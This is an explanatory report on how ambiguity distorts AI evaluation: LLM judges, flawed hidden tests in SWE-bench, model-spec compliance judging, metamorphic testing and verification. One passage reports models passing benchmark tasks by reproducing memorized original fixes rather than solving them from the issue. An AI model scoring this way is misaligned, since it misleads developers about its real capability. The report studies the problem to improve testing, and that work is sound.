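The comparison with the majority leaves out three responses on which the annotators split evenly. The figure of 0.93 therefore shows that the judge is reliable when the answer is clear, but it does not measure how the judge handles responses that people might reasonably label in two ways. Kappa also treats errors in both directions alike. When the judge disagreed with the majority here, it almost always called a response incorrect that the annotators had called correct. For a safety test, that is much better than the opposite error, so a developer should report wrong passes and wrong failures separately.

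Another common check compares the judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. In *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, the judge agreed with human pass-or-fail labels 82.6 per cent of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 79.3 per cent. *MSI-Bench* concludes that the judge is statistically indistinguishable from an additional annotator. This is useful evidence, but a judge can exceed human agreement by always giving the more popular answer, as in the example of the doctors who split 60/40.

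A single label can also hide ambiguity in the output. When comparing its judges with people, *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) found two replies containing "it is your call, go ahead", which a reader can reasonably take as permission or as a recommendation. With a response set, raters could mark both readings, and a judge that marked both would receive full credit.

Breaking a broad question into narrower ones removes some disagreement without needing response sets. *JudgeProfile* (2026) asked 21 LLM judges to compare pairs of responses, both overall and on individual attributes.

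| Response pairs | Number | Judges agree on the overall winner | Judges agree on individual attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected as subjective | 11,524 | 49.8% | 84.3% |
| All others | 38,489 | 81.1% | 89.0% |

The low figure for overall winners is partly due to how the researchers selected the pairs. But on those same pairs, the judges mostly agreed about the attributes, which suggests that much of their disagreement about winners was over how to weigh the attributes. The hospital could likewise ask separately whether a response was polite, was complete and left the time of the dose uncertain, but it would still have to decide how much each answer should count.

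A coarser scale also makes agreement easier, though it discards distinctions. *AuAu* (2026), which tests language models for authoritarian views, had two annotators place responses on a scale of agreement. The exact position proved partly subjective, so the researchers scored their LLM judges only on which side of the scale the judges chose. Even so, the judges they selected missed 62 per cent of the cases they were supposed to detect (a true positive rate of 0.38), though their false positive rate was only 0.03.

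Measuring the spread of a judge's answers requires running it more than once on the same item. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that the same LLM judge gives inconsistent scores when it rates the same text repeatedly. A developer who runs a judge once on item B and gets "Yes" can't tell whether it always answers "Yes" or only slightly more than half the time.

### A range instead of a single score

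Developers often can't afford to collect response sets for a whole test. Guerdan and colleagues (2024) propose reporting a range that allows for the missing response sets. They define a system's true performance by the lenient standard, as the probability that its answer is in the valid response set. The usual score is the probability that the answer matches the gold label.

In tests on randomly generated data, the usual score understated true performance, and the gap grew as more items had several valid answers. When the gold label is always one of the valid answers, the score errs in this direction because every match is correct and some mismatches are too. Under the strict standard, the usual score can instead overstate performance, because it gives full credit to an assistant that guesses the stored time.

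The paper proposes two ways to calculate the range. The prevalence bound uses an estimate of how many items have several valid answers, which a developer can get by examining a random sample. The partition bound also uses which items these are. The developer can find them by sorting the items by how much the raters agreed and treating those below a cut-off as having several valid answers.

Knowing which items have several valid answers can narrow the estimate of a system's accuracy more than knowing only how many there are. Suppose every gold label is valid and a system matches the label on 170 of 200 items, or 85 per cent. The developer estimates that 40 items have several valid answers. All 30 mismatches could be among those 40, so the system's true accuracy could be anywhere from 85 to 100 per cent. If the developer then identifies the 40 items and finds only 12 of the mismatches among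 them, the other 18 must be errors. The system therefore has between 170 and 182 correct answers, or 85 to 91 per cent.

If the pass mark is 90 per cent, the system passes only if at least 10 of the 12 doubtful answers are valid. The developer can check those 12 by hand, which is much less work than collecting response sets for 200 items.

The accuracy of such a range depends on the method for finding the doubtful items. Raters can agree on an ambiguous item because they all share one reading, as a group of American football fans might with "Cheesehead". That item would count as clear if items were sorted by agreement, and the upper end of the range would be too low. Raters can also disagree because some made mistakes, which would make the upper end too high.

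### The cost of accepting more answers

The upper end of the range is the system's score if every doubtful answer was acceptable. A developer who reports only that figure gives the system credit for guesses. When an ambiguous question has two options, the valid response set contains both, so any answer passes. If 40 per cent of the items in a yes-or-no test are ambiguous, a program that answers at random gets half of the clear items right and all of the ambiguous ones, so it scores 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70. With one gold label per item, it would score about 0.50. The ambiguous items raise every system's score and don't help distinguish good systems from bad ones.

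Someone has to choose the threshold τ, which limits how many answers can pass. If 15 per cent of raters think that "at eight" could mean a pain score of eight, a threshold of 0.1 accepts an assistant that withholds the drug until the pain is severe, while a threshold of 0.2 rejects it. Guerdan and colleagues treat the cut-off as a policy decision, because the ratings alone can't determine how much support an answer needs. The right level also depends on how much harm a wrong reading would do, which none of the four rules measures.

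Response-set questions may also encourage raters to accept too many answers. The crowdworkers who judged paraphrases for Liu and colleagues accepted nearly half of the distractors. This error belongs in E in the equation above, and it raises the endorsement rates of wrong answers. A developer can measure it by including some clearly wrong options and counting how often raters accept them.

Checking an output against a list of acceptable answers can also pass a response whose parts contradict each other. Suppose the assistant schedules the dose for 8 pm but tells the nurse, "I've set it for tomorrow morning." Each part is correct under a different reading of the request, so a scorer that checks the parts separately will pass both, although no single reading makes the whole response correct. To catch this error, the test file should store each acceptable answer with the reading that justifies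 it, and the scorer should pass a response only if one reading justifies every part.

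## Underspecified tasks and tests that reject valid answers

Many tests check whether a program meets a written requirement, usually a sentence in ordinary language. If the customer, programmer and tester interpret that sentence differently, the tester's interpretation determines which programs pass. Most evidence on how often tests reject correct work for this reason comes from coding benchmarks, where an auditor can run a rejected program and see what it does.

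### Requirements that people read differently

In *Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections*, Kamsties, Berry and Paech (2001) argue that ambiguity in requirements causes trouble mainly because nobody notices it. Each reader settles on one meaning and assumes everyone else reads the requirement the same way, so developers can build the wrong product while believing it is what the customer wanted. For example, "The product shall show the weather for the next 24 hours" could mean showing a forecast for the next day or showing current conditions continuously for a day.

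Another of their examples is a requirement to shut off a water tank's pumps if the level "remains above 100 meters for more than 4 seconds". Waves keep changing the level, so an engineer has to choose one figure to compare with 100. It could be the mean level over the past four seconds, the median, the root mean square (a kind of average common in engineering) or the minimum. The software engineers assumed the minimum without noticing the other three.

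Suppose that waves move the level smoothly up and down between 98 and 112 metres every two seconds. The mean and the median are 105 metres and the root mean square is slightly higher, so the pumps shut off under those three interpretations. The minimum is 98 metres, so under the fourth they keep running. If the same engineers wrote a test with this wave as its input, they would store "pumps on" as the correct output, and their program would pass. A colleague's program that used the mean would fail the test, although it would be safer.

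Readers often can't see such ambiguities without knowing the application. In one requirements document that Kamsties and colleagues cite, inspectors found 4 ambiguities that any careful reader of the language could see and 54 that depended on knowledge of the project. For example, in a requirement that pressing two buttons turns "the alarm" off, "the alarm" may mean the alarm now sounding or the device's ability to sound any alarm. A bedside monitor built to the second reading would leave the patient unprotected.

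Translating the requirement into a formal language doesn't solve the problem, because an engineer who has misread it will state the wrong meaning precisely. According to Kamsties and colleagues, the most effective check is to have several people interpret each requirement separately and compare their interpretations, but this is practical only for small sets of requirements.

### Hidden tests in SWE-bench

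SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, tests whether language models can fix real software. In each task, the model receives an issue (a user's report of a problem) from one of 12 public Python projects, along with the code as it stood before the fix. The model changes the code, and the benchmark then runs tests the model has not seen. The project's developers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so the tests may reject other fixes that work equally well.

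OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that a setting called "copy" had no effect, and asked whether they had missed something. A model could reasonably respond by making the setting work, but the hidden test requires a warning that the setting is obsolete, in the exact words the developers chose after a discussion the model can't see.

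OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three people reviewing each one. At least one reviewer found that the issue seriously lacked detail in 38.3 per cent of the tasks, and that the tests might reject valid solutions in 61.1 per cent. OpenAI discarded the 68.3 per cent of tasks in which any reviewer found a serious fault, and published 500 of the rest as SWE-bench Verified.

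Many faults survived this screening. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4 per cent of the problems. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required specific implementation details that the description did not mention. In 18.8 per cent, they required additional functions, and the other 5.1 per cent had various faults.

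A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, shows the first kind of flaw. The issue reported that pylint's diagram-drawing program ignored type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a variable holds. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name. The issue never mentions the name, so a model that fixes the diagrams with a differently named function fails before the tests check the diagrams. The issue is unambiguous, since any competent developer would know what the user wanted, but it has many correct solutions and the tests accept only those that use this name.

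A task from sympy, a mathematics library, shows the second kind. The library's function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a given number a when divided by p. The issue reported that the function missed the solution x = 0 when p divides a. The developers fixed this and two other problems in the same change, and the hidden tests cover all three. Models often fixed the reported problem correctly but failed the tests because they had not fixed the other two, which the issue did not mention.

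The figure of 59.4 per cent cannot be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected problems that a strong model found difficult, and a faulty test can make a problem difficult. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4 per cent of the 500, and the 362 that OpenAI did not select may include more. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has called the benchmark's error rate relatively low. But even a rate of 16 per cent matters when the leading models' scores differ by a few points.

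### Why a memorised fix passes

SWE-bench takes its tasks from public projects, so a model may have seen the original fix during training, which would help it pass tests that require details the issue doesn't state. Suppose a developer could reasonably give a new function any of ten names, but the test accepts only one. A model that works from the issue and picks one of the ten at random will pass one time in ten, while a model that has memorized the original fix will pass every time. If both can repair the fault equally well, the difference in their scores reflects memorization.

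OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its reviewers had judged almost impossible. One task, from the web framework Django, had tests that required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce the original fixes for some tasks from only short prompts.

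If no model could pass the 82 flawed problems without such knowledge, the most a model could fairly score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6 per cent. The best published score at the time was 80.9 per cent. OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

### The audits of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks. Its designers tried to prevent the earlier problems by adding written requirements to each issue and describing any new functions the tests would call. In May 2026, the company Datacurve published an audit of 30 of these tasks. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve collected three attempts at each task from each of ten model set-ups and asked an LLM judge whether each attempt solved the problem. According to the judge, the benchmark's tests rejected correct solutions 24 per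 cent of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5 per cent of the time. Datacurve's website gives 25 and 8 per cent. The sample was small, the method counts any mistake by the judge as a mistake by the tests, and Datacurve was launching a competing benchmark.

OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter selected 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task. The company estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew the recommendation it had made five months earlier.

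Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked only for tests that are too strict, or incomplete, meaning that they reject some correct answers. They gave two LLM judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the task description and the tests. Each judge had to imagine several competent developers who each wrote a correct fix from the description alone, and decide whether every fix would pass. A task's tests counted as too strict only if both judges agreed that they were. On tasks with known answers, this method caught 89 per cent of the tests that were too strict and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the sound ones.

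| Tasks | Who judged them | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 138 difficult problems | At least six engineers each | Serious flaws of any kind | 59.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, all 500 | Two LLM judges | Tests that reject some correct fixes | 23% |
| SWE-bench Pro, all 731 | Filter, AI agents and a researcher | Broken tasks of any kind | 27.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, all 731 | Filter, then five engineers each | Broken tasks of any kind | 34.1% |
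| SWE-bench Pro, all 731 | Two LLM judges | Tests that reject some correct fixes | 35% |

One flagged task in SWE-bench Verified concerns a form where users select a date. According to the issue, the form should not crash when someone submits an enormous number for the year, but the hidden test requires it to return exactly "0-0-0". The test would reject a fix that returned the numbers the user submitted, even though the form already does this for other invalid dates.

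The 30 best systems on SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31 per cent of the flagged tasks and 88 per cent of the others. To find out whether the tests caused this gap, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged tests, then regraded 2,186 solutions that had failed. Of these, 61 per cent passed. If all the solutions that passed are correct, the systems' scores should be up to 12 percentage points higher. But some may be wrong, because looser tests also accept wrong solutions. When the researchers required the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29 per cent of the solutions that had failed those tests passed.

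Tests can also be too lenient. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, checked 100 random tasks and found this to be the most common fault. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supply an email address, so they don't check the new feature. Such a test is unsound because it can accept a wrong program. A test can be too strict about one detail and too lenient about another, so a single error rate for a benchmark can hide faults that push scores in opposite directions.

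### Repairing the task description

A benchmark's maintainers can often repair an overly strict task by telling the model what the test requires. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Most of the repairs corrected faults in the grading software. In 141 tasks, the main problem was a requirement missing from the description. The team repaired 119 of these, usually by adding a short statement, and discarded the other 22.

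One task asked for a program that lists the applications on a Mac. If the program can't read an application's name, it has to use the name of the application's folder. Some models therefore reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". The description required models to preserve names exactly, so "Sample.app" was a reasonable answer. No system had solved this task until the engineers added that the program should remove ".app". After that change, all five systems in the comparison solved it.

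The team checked its engineers' repairs by giving each revised description to a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its fix. It kept the revision only if that engineer's program passed the hidden tests. This shows that the description is enough for one competent person to pass, but not that every correct program would pass. The second engineer may choose the same function name or error message as the first out of habit.

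The best system, which used Claude Opus 5, solved 99.4 per cent of the 642 tasks in the new version. This suggests that faulty tasks caused many of the earlier failures. However, the new version also leaves out 89 tasks, and its rules can't prevent models from reproducing fixes from their training data.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested repairs more directly in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, using SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training models. When a test looked too strict, an AI agent wrote a fix that followed the issue but differed from the original fix in the doubtful detail. The researchers counted the test as faulty only if it rejected such a fix and the model considered the fix reasonable. By this standard, 55 per cent of 2,001 tasks had a faulty test. Two of the researchers then checked 45 of the suspect requirements without seeing the models'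 verdicts. For 33 of them, both agreed that the issue and the code had left the detail open.

Adding the missing requirements gave a small model an average of 2.1 more successes in eight attempts. Its success did not change on tasks that the researchers retested unchanged. On one task, adding a single sentence raised its successes from zero to seven out of eight. The model could already do that task and had lacked only the information that the test required.

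### Ambiguous items in other benchmarks

Question-and-answer benchmarks have similar faults. In 2025, Vendrow and colleagues produced "platinum" versions of 15 existing benchmarks by correcting or removing questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Leading models still made mistakes on some simple questions in the revised versions, and developers could now attribute those mistakes to the models rather than the questions.

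Checking every question by hand takes a lot of work, so Truong and colleagues (2025) used statistics to choose which ones experts should review. For example, a question is suspicious if models with high overall scores tend to get it wrong while weaker models get it right. Experts found that up to 84 per cent of the flagged questions were faulty. The method is less likely to find an ambiguous question if the strongest models interpret it as its author did, because their answers will then match the answer key.

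Harris and colleagues (2025) estimated that about 5.5 per cent of the questions in a benchmark on UK public health guidance were ambiguous or invalid. That is far lower than the rates for coding tasks, but two systems that score 93 and 96 per cent on such a test could differ only in how they answered the faulty questions.

### Written rules for model behaviour

AI companies also write requirements for how their models should behave. OpenAI publishes a long document called a model specification, with principles such as assuming that users have good intentions. A tester can check whether a response follows these rules, but people and models may interpret the rules differently.

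Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They generated more than 300,000 requests that force a model to choose between two values, such as following a user's instructions and giving accurate business advice. They then gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full specification and asked each to judge whether responses from OpenAI's models complied with it.

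Across 5,000 responses, the three pairs of judges agreed 67.5, 72.4 and 76.8 per cent of the time, an average of 72 per cent. The judges flagged about 40 per cent of responses as problematic, so they would have agreed about half the time by chance, and their kappa was only 0.42.

In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science course that left out evolution and climate change, and the model outlined other topics. The o3 judge rated the response compliant because it contained nothing false. Claude rated it a violation of the factual accuracy rule because it omitted two established theories. In another case, a user asked how a bank assesses the risk of a loan, and the model gave a simplified example. Claude accepted the response as educational, while o3 flagged the lack of a warning about financial advice. Neither judge was stricter in both cases, so adjusting for a judge's general strictness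 would not remove the disagreement. The researchers checked disagreements like these and attributed most to different interpretations of the rules rather than oversights.

How a tester combines the judges' verdicts can greatly change the result. Among the requests on which OpenAI's models differed most, all five models broke the rules in 9.7 per cent of cases if a majority of judges had to object to each response, and in 49.4 per cent if one objection was enough. A compliance rate therefore means little unless the company also reports how it combined the verdicts.

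These rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary requests, because the researchers designed the requests to create conflicts. Some conflicts also have nothing to do with unclear wording. A request for dangerous information that might serve legitimate research can set the rule about good intentions against a rule about preventing harm. Defining the words more precisely wouldn't settle such a case unless the specification also gave one rule priority.

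### The effect of deleting ambiguous items

The usual remedy for ambiguous test items is to delete them, which makes the remaining scores easier to interpret. When OpenAI reduced SWE-bench to its Verified version, GPT-4o's best score rose from 16 to 33.2 per cent. Part of the increase came from a larger share of easy tasks, but OpenAI also found higher scores among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if it had removed tasks that were impossible to pass.

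An easier method is to delete every task that no model solves. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that this works poorly on a set of 512 training tasks. Tests rejected correct fixes in 57 of the 77 tasks that a small model never solved, and in 85 of the tasks that it sometimes solved. Deleting the unsolved tasks would therefore leave 60 per cent of the faulty ones in place. In one of these, the issue asked for a warning without specifying the text, and the hidden test required the original wording. Training on that task rewards a model for guessing or recalling that wording. Models trained on properly checked tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two other benchmarks than models trained on the original set. Replacing the unsolved tasks with ones that the model sometimes solved produced no such gain on average.

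Even careful deletion removes the cases that would show how a system handles ambiguity. Suppose the hospital deletes the 12 ambiguous instructions from its suite of 200. An assistant that always guesses and one that asks the nurse can both score 100 per cent on the remaining 188. If 6 per cent of the instructions on the ward are ambiguous and the first assistant guesses wrongly half the time, it will schedule 3 doses in every 100 for the wrong time, and the hospital's test results will not show the problem.

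*SWE-Bench Pro*, Scale Labs' description of its own benchmark, lists the removal of ambiguous or underspecified issues as a weakness of earlier benchmarks. But adding the missing details to every task, as Scale Labs tried to do, also removes the ambiguity. Real users will still write incomplete reports, and a high score on the repaired tasks doesn't show how a model will handle those reports.

A designer can avoid this loss by keeping both versions of a repaired task. The complete version tests whether the system can do the work, while the original tests whether it notices that something is missing, as long as the scoring accepts any reasonable solution and gives credit for asking a useful question. The designer should keep the two scores separate, since an average could hide the fact that a system writes excellent code but never asks what the user meant.

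Deleting every test that checks an unstated requirement would also go too far. Aggarwal and Hu treat a requirement as fair if a careful reader would infer it from the description or from existing practice. The nurse shouldn't have to tell the assistant to schedule the dose for her own patient and not for someone in the next bed, so a test can reasonably check this. It would be unreasonable to require one exact phrase in the confirmation message, unless another machine has to read that phrase.

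## Testing without a reference answer

All the tests described so far need someone to decide in advance which outputs are acceptable. Metamorphic testing avoids this by checking how two or more outputs relate. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method for programs whose answers are hard to check, such as one that finds the shortest route between two points in a large network. A tester may not know the shortest distance from x to y, but if every link works in both directions, the distance from y to x must be the same. If the program returns 34 one way and 31 the other, at least one answer is wrong.

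The method suits language models because there is plenty of text but labelling it is expensive. Terragni points out that a tester can write a relation once and apply it to millions of unlabelled inputs.

### How a metamorphic test works

The tester takes a source input and changes it in a way whose effect on the correct output is known. This produces a follow-up input. The tester then runs the system on both inputs and compares the outputs. In symbols, a metamorphic relation for a system f has the form

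R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂)),

which means that whenever the inputs are related in one way, the outputs must be related in another. The test fails if the inputs satisfy R_in but the outputs do not satisfy R_out. The table gives three relations for a ward assistant that answers questions and marks statements true or false.

| Change | Source input | Follow-up input | Expected outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
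| Paraphrase | "Has she had her second dose?" | "Did she get dose number two?" | Same answer |
| Negation | "She has had her second dose." | "She has not had her second dose." | Opposite verdicts |
| Irrelevant sentence | "Has she had her second dose?" | "The lift is broken. Has she had her second dose?" | Same answer |

*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) describes a test of GPT-4o. The source input was a one-sentence passage, "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque", with a question about which geological features glaciers form. GPT-4o was told to use only the passage and to write "unknown" if it could not answer. The follow-up input was the same text with extra spaces, which should not affect the answer. The test failed because GPT-4o answered "unknown" to the source input and "cirque" to the follow-up.

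This fault could be detected without a stored answer, but someone had to read the passage to find out which output was wrong. The passage says that glaciers form in cirques, not that they form cirques, so "unknown" was right. Glaciers do carve out cirques, so a tester who relied on general knowledge might have marked the correct output as wrong.

### The LLMorph study

The same researchers used their tool, LLMorph, in a larger study, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025). They collected 191 metamorphic relations from 44 earlier papers and implemented 36 of them. They ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2, using samples from four labelled datasets, which cover questions about a passage, inference between two sentences, sentiment, and the relation between two people or things named in a text.

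On average, 18 per cent of the tests failed. The rate was 14 per cent for GPT-4, 18 for Llama 3.1 and 21 for Hermes 2, but it varied far more between relations, from 0 to 80 per cent. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may fail less often.

Cho and colleagues checked more than 900 of the failures by hand and judged 62 per cent to be real faults and the rest false alarms. They sampled equally from every combination of model, task and relation, so the shares among all the failures may differ. The most common cause of false alarms was a change that altered the input too much or too little. For example, a program that imitates spelling mistakes turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile. A model that cannot interpret the altered question has not necessarily made an error.

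Other false alarms arose when the tool compared the outputs. It measured how similar two answers were in meaning, and sometimes classed "unknown" and a longer reply to the same effect as different. It also reported a fault when a model described the relation between Charles I and Charles II as "son" in one output and "successor" in the other, although both are acceptable. Even without a stored answer, metamorphic testing therefore needs a rule for deciding when two different outputs are both right.

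Running a test again doesn't reliably expose a false alarm. When the researchers ran failed tests ten times, 46 per cent of the false alarms caused by a bad change to the input recurred every time, compared with 21 per cent of the real faults. If a rewrite changes the meaning of a question, the system will keep giving a different answer.

Because the datasets had labels, the researchers could also check whether the model's answer to each source input was correct.

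| | Source answer matches the label | Source answer differs from the label |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation fails | 11% | 10% |

The relations missed most of the wrong answers. The source answer was wrong according to the label in 37 per cent of tests, but the relation failed in only about a quarter of those, or 10 per cent of all tests. About a third of the tests that passed had a wrong source answer. Some of those answers may have been acceptable, because the researchers kept one label at random when several were correct for the same two names. But in the questions about a passage, 24 per cent of the passing tests also had a wrong source answer.

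Conversely, 11 per cent of the tests failed even though the source answer was right. Where these failures weren't false alarms, the system had wrongly answered the follow-up input, which was not in the labelled dataset. Metamorphic tests can therefore find faults that testing against the original labels would miss.

### When a changed answer is right

Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reviewed 93 studies in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* and warned that small differences in wording can legitimately change the expected response. A metamorphic relation that is too strong then produces false alarms, while one that is too weak misses faults.

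Ambiguity creates this problem when a paraphrase keeps only one of the original's readings. Suppose a patient has scans on Wednesday and Friday and a blood test on Friday. A nurse tells the assistant, "Cancel the scans and blood tests on Friday," and it cancels Friday's two appointments. The tester paraphrases the request as "Cancel the scans and Friday's blood tests," and the assistant cancels Wednesday's scan as well. The test fails because the outputs differ, but each output is right under a reasonable reading of its request.

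The paraphrase x′ has fewer readings than the original x, so I(x′,c) is smaller than I(x,c). The relation "same output" is fair only if the two sets of readings are equal. Even then, the assistant might choose one reading for x and another for x′. Both outputs would meet the lenient standard, but the failed test would still be useful because it would show that the assistant is guessing.

Negating a sentence can introduce a second reading. If seven of ten patients have had their dose, "All the patients have had their dose" is false. The negated sentence, "All the patients have not had their dose", is true if it means that some have missed it and false if it means that nobody has had it. An assistant that answers "false" both times breaks the relation that negation should reverse the answer, but it has not necessarily made a mistake.

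Testers can reduce such false alarms by checking their paraphrases. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write several versions of factual and mathematical questions, then removed those worded too much like the original. A second step checked that each version asked for exactly the same information as the original, and a third checked that the two entailed each other. When people checked about 1,250 pairs, their agreement was between 92 and 98 per cent, depending on the dataset.

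The researchers put these questions to 13 models, with settings that minimised random variation. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than about five points, but this hid much larger changes on individual questions. On one set of factual questions, GPT-3.5 scored 9.1 per cent with the original wording and 6.8 per cent when each question was scored by its most common result across all the wordings. Yet the result for 21.8 per cent of the questions changed between correct, incorrect and not attempted.

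The checks on the paraphrases may have missed some changes of meaning. On a set of school mathematics problems, all 13 models scored between 3.3 and 6.4 points lower across the paraphrases than on the originals. Changes of meaning in a few per cent of the paraphrases could explain this drop, though the models may also have memorised the original wordings. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks did not change their conclusions.

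Checking that an ambiguous input and its paraphrase entail each other should rule out paraphrases that drop a reading. But this works only if the checking program recognises both readings of the input, and language models often find just one.

### When a wrong reading passes every test

A system can also satisfy every relation while consistently misunderstanding its users. Suppose the ward's assistant always takes "eight" to mean the next eight o'clock, but nurses giving instructions in the afternoon mean eight the next morning. The tester tries four versions of the instruction.

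| Instruction | Action | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| "Give the second dose at eight." | Schedules 8 pm | – |
| "Her second dose is due at eight." | Schedules 8 pm | Pass: same output |
| "The lift is broken. Give the second dose at eight." | Schedules 8 pm | Pass: same output |
| "Do not give the second dose at eight." | Schedules nothing | Pass: the dose is withheld |

The assistant passes the test, but every patient gets the second dose twelve hours early. Testing more paraphrases would not reveal the error, because the assistant would give the same wrong time for all of them.

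The tester could add the missing detail to the instruction and require 8 pm for "eight this evening" and 8 am for "eight tomorrow morning". This would catch an assistant that ignores the detail, but it would not show whether the assistant interprets a plain "eight" as the nurse intended.

This limitation may matter more as models improve. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examined errors that a model repeats when it answers the same question several times. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew larger, but repeated errors stayed as common or became more common. The study varied the model's random choices, not the wording of the question. If the same pattern holds for paraphrased questions, consistency tests will find a smaller share of errors as models grow.

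### Proving that every input in a region gets the same output

A metamorphic test checks the paraphrase relation on a limited number of rewrites. Formal verification tries to prove that a system gives the same output for every input in a defined region, which extends the relation to inputs nobody has tried. The proof is useful only if every sentence in the region means the same thing, at least in the respects that affect the output.

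One way to define the region is to limit how many words can be replaced. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies that a text classifier's output stays the same when someone replaces up to a certain number of words in a sentence. If that number is one, the region around "Give the second dose at eight" includes "Skip the second dose at eight". A classifier that sorts orders into "give" and "withhold" must then label both the same way to meet the guarantee, so it gets one of them wrong.

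Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *NLP verification*, define regions by meaning instead. They start with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a sentence as a point in space. Ideally, sentences with similar meanings have nearby points. They rewrite each sentence several times, draw a box around the resulting points, and use a verifier to try to prove that a neural network gives every point in the box the same label.

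Casadio and colleagues' networks recognise medical queries and questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. The networks are small because, according to the researchers, even the best verifier can handle only tens of millions of parameters, while modern language models have billions. They propose placing such a network in front of a chatbot to send sensitive questions to a more tightly controlled system.

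Larger boxes can contain more real sentences but are harder to verify. The verifier succeeded for up to 99.6 per cent of very small boxes around single sentences, but such a box might contain no real sentence except the original. Boxes ten times as wide contained up to 48 per cent of a set of new rewrites, but the verifier succeeded for at most about 5 per cent of these boxes. Boxes drawn around actual rewrites offered a better compromise.

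More seriously, a box may contain a sentence with a different meaning. One user message in the study was "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" A language model rewrote it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", dropping the question of whether the chatbot is human. If both sentences fall inside a verified box, the proof guarantees that the network will mislabel the second one.

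To measure how often this happens, the researchers embed sentences that belong to a different class and check whether any fall inside the boxes:

embedding error = (boxes containing at least one sentence of another class) / (all boxes).

The preprint *NLP Verification* (2024) reports that 3 of the 3,400 boxes for questions about machine identity contained sentences from the other class. This was the highest rate, at 0.09 per cent, and the three boxes together contained 101 of the 40,270 sentences from that class. None of the 989 boxes for medical queries contained a sentence from the other class.

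These rates are low, but they cover only the sentences the researchers tried. They also depend on labels that people may dispute. Two annotators checked 290 rewrites, and each thought most had kept their original label. But they often disagreed about which ones had, with an agreement score of only 0.29, where 1 is perfect. One original question was whether having emotions would "make you a computer or an actual human", and its rewrite was whether feeling would "make it a machine or a person". Both annotators rated the two as very similar, yet both thought the label had changed, since the rewrite was no longer about the chatbot.

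*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) makes the judgement about meaning explicit. Its method requires one list of edits that preserve a sentence's meaning and another of edits that change it. It then calculates

Δ² = (smallest distance for a meaning-changing edit)² − (largest distance for a meaning-preserving edit)²,

where the distances show how far each edit moves the sentence's embedding. A positive result certifies that the embedding separates the two lists. But someone has to write them, and an ambiguous sentence may not fit either. Changing "at eight" to "at 8 pm" preserves the nurse's meaning if she meant the evening and changes it if she meant the morning.

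### From consistency to correctness

Consistency tests can show that some answers are wrong, but not that the rest are right. If two wordings of a question have the same single correct answer and a system answers them differently, at least one of its answers is wrong. So if the answers differ for a share d of such pairs, at least d/2 of all the answers are wrong. The test gives no upper limit on the share of wrong answers, because a system whose answers never differ could be wrong every time.

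The LLMorph results show how loose this lower limit can be. If 62 per cent of the failures were real, about 11 per cent of the tests exposed a fault, so at least 5.6 per cent of the answers were wrong. By the datasets' labels, 37 per cent of the source answers were wrong. The lower limit does not hold for ambiguous inputs, because two different answers may both be acceptable.

The tests still take little effort to run, and they help developers notice changes and find inputs that deserve attention. Terragni recommends running them whenever a developer changes the model or its instructions, and checking whether the failure rate rises. A hospital could also ask nurses to review the pairs that fail, since each may reveal a fault or an ambiguous instruction. But if the assistant always schedules 8 pm, "Give the second dose at eight" will never produce a failing pair, and the hospital will discover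 the error only by asking nurses what time they meant.

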